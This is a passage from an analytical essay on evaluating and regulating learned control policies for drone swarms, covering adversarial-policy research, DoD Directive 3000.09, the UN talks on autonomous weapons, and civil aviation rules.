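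Teams with learned policies can develop private habits like this without anyone choosing them. The methods in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) helped policies work better with partners they had not trained with, in tests that included a cooperative cooking game. For aircraft, a shared written rule such as "dodge right" would be simpler to check, but every maker would have to adopt it and every drone would have to recognise its teammates.

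### What combat researchers measure

Most recent papers on learned combat policies focus on whether the policy wins. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports win rates of 87 to 94 per cent for teams of 10 to 20 pursuers against equal numbers of evaders. The method is meant to handle unknown enemy strategies, among other uncertainties, but in the tests every evader followed the same formula, which attracted it to its goal and repelled it from everything else. The main results cover reward, decision time and win rate, but give no separate figure for collisions.

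Defensive systems have similar gaps. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* tested its policy only against attackers whose paths were fixed in advance, and left decoys and coordinated attackers to future work. The policy's reward falls when a drone hits one of three protected zones, but it ignores where destroyed drones land, so wreckage falling on people outside the zones would not lower it. The system is meant to advise a human operator, who would have to consider that danger.

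Selmonaj and colleagues measured one kind of accident, the destruction of friendly aircraft. Their standard reward already penalised the aircraft that fired. When they also penalised the aircraft that was hit, friendly fire decreased, but more battles ended in draws. They kept the standard reward, concluding that accepting the risk could improve combat performance. That may be reasonable in a simulation of tactics, but a safety reviewer would want to set the acceptable rate of friendly fire before comparing wins.

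Dantas and colleagues tested their policy in simulated two-against-two battles at a constant altitude, and they warn that it may have overfit to opponents that could not adapt. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. This is evidence that the tactics make sense to experts, but it does not give a failure rate. Each battle also ended whenever a higher-priority branch of the behaviour tree took over. The scores therefore exclude what happens after the collision-avoidance branch takes control, which a safety engineer would most want to see.

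A better evaluation would freeze the policy, train several new opponents against it, and reward some of them for causing collisions or boundary violations instead of for winning. This would still give only a lower limit on the danger, because a more persistent enemy might find worse failures.

### Does a readable policy help the enemy?

Readable rules could make a captured drone more useful to an enemy. The thresholds that help testers choose missions would also help the enemy predict the drones' behavior and find their weaknesses. Finding the same weaknesses in a neural network usually takes a long search.

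Hiding the policy is weak protection, though. Gleave and colleagues' attackers saw only the victims' actions, not their weights. The Go attackers could also run the victim's network on positions of their choice, but they didn't have its weights either. The original Go attack also worked against other programs, so some attacks need even less access. An enemy that captures a drone with a neural network on board can also distil the network into rules.

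Secrecy can still delay an enemy. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million simulated steps, far more practice than an enemy could get from a few encounters in the air. Without a captured controller or a good imitation to practise against, an enemy would be slow to find a weakness. An enemy who could read the policy might find the same weakness in an afternoon. Secrecy matters most for tactics that depend on surprise, and less for a rule such as "keep 5 metres from teammates", which anyone can infer by watching the drones.

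Readable rules also help developers, who can start looking for weaknesses before the enemy does. They do not have to publish the rules or store them on the drone in readable form, since inspectors can study the original while the drone carries a compiled and encrypted version. Repairs may be easier too. People easily learn to recognise the pattern behind the main attack on Go programs, yet the program KataGo kept losing to variations of it after training on many examples. In a readable policy, an engineer could try to add the missing rule directly, although that helps only if the policy performs well enough to use.

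The safest assumption is that the enemy will eventually obtain the controller, so designers can look for policies that remain acceptable when the enemy knows them. The random choice between formations A and B is one such policy, because the collision rate stays at 10 per cent even if the enemy has read the program and knows both probabilities. The team only has to keep the next random draw secret.

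## What evidence do laws and standards demand?

None of the main military or civil rules requires a drone team to have a readable controller. Authorities mostly ask for test results, legal or safety reviews, and interfaces that operators can understand. Some also want software that people can explain, but they rarely specify who must understand what. Much of this is policy or advice rather than law.

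### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets out how staff of the US Department of Defense may develop and use autonomous weapons. It binds the department and the armed forces but is an internal policy, not a law. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, so it does not cover a swarm that only takes photographs.

The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to confirm each target. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same point about the 2012 version.

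Its other requirements call for different kinds of evidence:

| Requirement | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|
| The weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt | Test record, including opponents trained to beat it |
| It completes an attack within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Proof that the controller obeys the limits, plus a monitor in flight |
| Testers analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour | Test record for the whole team, not just one drone |
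| Trained operators readily understand the interface | Test record with operators |
| Critical safety features still work after a software change | Repeated tests, or a proof that does not depend on the changed part |

DoD asks for "verification" throughout but never specifies a mathematical proof, so a developer could try to meet every requirement in the table with tests.

The directive comes closest to asking for a readable controller when it requires a weapon's technology and data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". How much a developer must do to meet this requirement depends on how much harm a mistaken attack or outside interference could cause. The glossary defines neither "explainable" nor "relevant personnel", so a developer who offers a decision tree and one who offers a neural network with Shapley values could both claim to comply.

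The rules on software changes are easier to apply to a readable controller. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, testers must look for new "operating states" after every change. If the change affects how the system moves between states, they may have to repeat the operational tests on the whole system. If the controller is a state machine, engineers can look for these changes by comparing its old and new diagrams. A neural network has no list of states, so testers would have to define some, such as "searching" and "attacking", and infer from test flights whether retraining had altered how the system moves between them.

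DoD also publishes non-binding advice for developers. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested situations. It recommends splitting the system and its mission into parts and testing repeatedly, but it does not tell developers to avoid neural networks. It also acknowledges that DoD's measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature. That makes it harder to check whether operators understand a swarm.

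### Which swarms need senior approval?

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before it enters service. The first group examines the design and test plans, and the second examines the test results, training and interface. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

Many swarms can avoid this process. DoD exempts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of them, such as a particular formation of tanks. Selecting a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not enough. The armed swarm in Florida would probably count as semi-autonomous, because Auterion reported that an operator assigned its objectives and authorised the strikes.

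DoD also exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. A defensive swarm like Lockheed Martin's might qualify. Tests and exercises do not count as entering service, so a swarm can join a trial without the second approval. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole process when the military need is urgent.

The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them, but it gives no measure of "substantially". Retraining a neural network can change every weight without changing any code, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the old approval still applies.

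Outsiders know little about how strictly officials apply these rules. A DoD spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). When Human Rights Watch asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. It is therefore unclear what evidence, if any, has persuaded the reviewers to approve a swarm.

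NATO's 2021 AI strategy uses similar language, listing "explainability and traceability" among its principles of responsible use. The strategy is a political commitment, and the principle does not specify a type of controller.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular weapons through its protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. On 4 September 2026, its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible future instrument, including a definition of such weapons.

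Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains why the definition could reach further than states intended. The definition covers any combination of weapons and other components that can together find, select and attack a target with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. In a networked team, one drone might detect a target, a second confirm it and a third attack, and they might swap roles on the next mission. Sari argues that unarmed equipment could count as part of the weapon merely because it can contribute. A scout drone that carries only a camera might then need a legal review.

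GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an expert group's draft from December 2025, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It recommended other measures, including realistic simulations and understandable interfaces. Under the draft, states "should" also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during a mission. That could rule out some drones that keep learning in flight.

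The draft did not mention explainability, but by the group's final week delegates were arguing over a paragraph that called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico and Peru supported such terms, while Australia and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, but she supported making a system's behaviour explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. She took "traceable" to mean that people could reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, and thought "explainable" already covered this.

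The chair then weakened the requirement. He said in a later United Nations transcript that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the new draft required only that people be able to understand the system. After the group adopted its report, he said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Developers could try to meet this requirement with a good test record, since it concerns what the weapon will do, not how its software decides. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced deletions and major changes at the last minute.

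The elements are not binding. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its understanding that they create no new legal obligations and that the word "must" reflects only existing ones.

A conference of the treaty's members in November could have authorised negotiations on a binding protocol, but the United States and Russia opposed this. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the final text says "elaborate". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. Løvold supports a treaty and strongly criticises the result, but JURIST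 gives a similar account of it.

Existing law applies to swarms. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's members to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify what tests or explanations a reviewer needs, and not every country has joined the protocol. Ukraine's delegate told the expert group that some countries outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some members have none.

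### Civil drones

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not regulate a purely military swarm. If a company also sold the same software for rescue work, the exclusion would not cover that use.

In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the EU's civil aviation safety agency, asks for explanations suited to different readers. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, list these readers as developers, end users, and the people responsible for governance and maintenance. If two rescue drones nearly collide, for example, the pilot only needs to know at the time which drone requires attention. The developer needs to find the rule or training fault that turned the drones towards each other, and an investigator later needs a log of what each drone observed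 and did.

Mehmeti and colleagues' own experiment shows how an explanation can look convincing without being good evidence. They trained a neural network to steer a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone, then measured how sensitive its highest estimate of future reward was to each input:

saliency = ∂Q_max/∂s

Here Q_max is the estimate for the best action, and s stands for the inputs. When the aircraft flew near the zone, the zone's coordinates had the highest saliency, which the researchers took as a sign that the network was concentrating on avoiding it. In the setup they describe, however, the zone never moves. Suppose its x-coordinate is always 20, and part of the network computes

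vx + b

Training cannot distinguish v = 1 and b = 0 from v = 0 and b = 20, because both give 20 on every flight. But the first pair has a sensitivity of 1 to the zone's position, and the second has none. High saliency therefore does not show that the aircraft would avoid the zone if someone moved it. A regulator could test this by moving the zone and rerunning the simulation.

The FAA set out its approach to learned software in its 2024 roadmap, which is a plan rather than a regulation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint standard on machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Such standards are not binding by themselves, but regulators can accept them as a way of meeting their rules, as they already do with DO-178C.

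The American rules on pilots are more concrete. The FAA's 2016 regulations for small drones prohibit one person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver. To get a waiver, an applicant must show that the flights would be safe, but can choose how. An operator with eight search drones could submit test records and describe the monitor that keeps them apart, or present a full assurance case. The rule is binding, but it applies in the same way whether a decision tree or a neural network controls the drones.

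### Are the demands too vague?

The Pentagon's directive gives no figures for acceptable risk or reliability, so two careful reviewers could apply it and reach opposite decisions. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work properly and for unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels". It also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Suppose a swarm completes 300 independent test missions without attacking anything it shouldn't. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its rate of such attacks is then about 1 per cent per mission. One reviewer might accept that rate for a swarm that defends a ship far from land, while another might insist on 0.1 per cent, which would take about 3,000 missions without such an attack.

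*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots is more concerned that the UN measures are optional. Its *Box IV* (2026) calls for the section on testing and training to become part of a binding agreement. An agreement that required "realistic simulation" would still need to define "realistic".

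The best argument for flexible wording is that weapons and missions differ too much for one threshold. Australia's delegate told the UN group that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. This links the standard to a purpose, and a reviewer could turn it into a test. For example, trained operators could watch 100 simulated missions and predict before each attack what the swarm would hit. The swarm would pass if they were right in at least 95 missions. This test would work for both readable and unreadable controllers, but it would provide little evidence about situations missing from the simulations.

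### Would stricter demands delay useful systems?

Strict evidence requirements would slow updates. Flying those 3,000 missions, at 10 minutes each, would take 50 days on a test range that operates 10 hours a day. A force that had to repeat them after every software update could release about seven versions a year. Simulations are much faster, but someone has to show that they match reality.

American officials already complain about delays in buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo was meant to reform the lengthy process of approving these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These complaints are about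 the process in general, so they do not show that safety tests caused the delays.

Russia's delegate argued instead at the UN that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. If a swarm did harm fewer civilians than the weapons it replaced, delaying its use by a year would mean more civilians were harmed. But deciding whether it does requires much of the evidence a strict rule would require, including how often the swarm misidentifies civilians.

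A rule that every controller must be readable could exclude learned policies that perform better, or encourage developers to submit decision trees too large for anyone to follow. A narrower rule could require proof only for the parts that keep drones apart and inside their permitted area, with test records for the rest. After retraining the tactical policy, engineers could keep any proof that did not depend on it, but they would have to repeat the tests of how the swarm chooses its targets.
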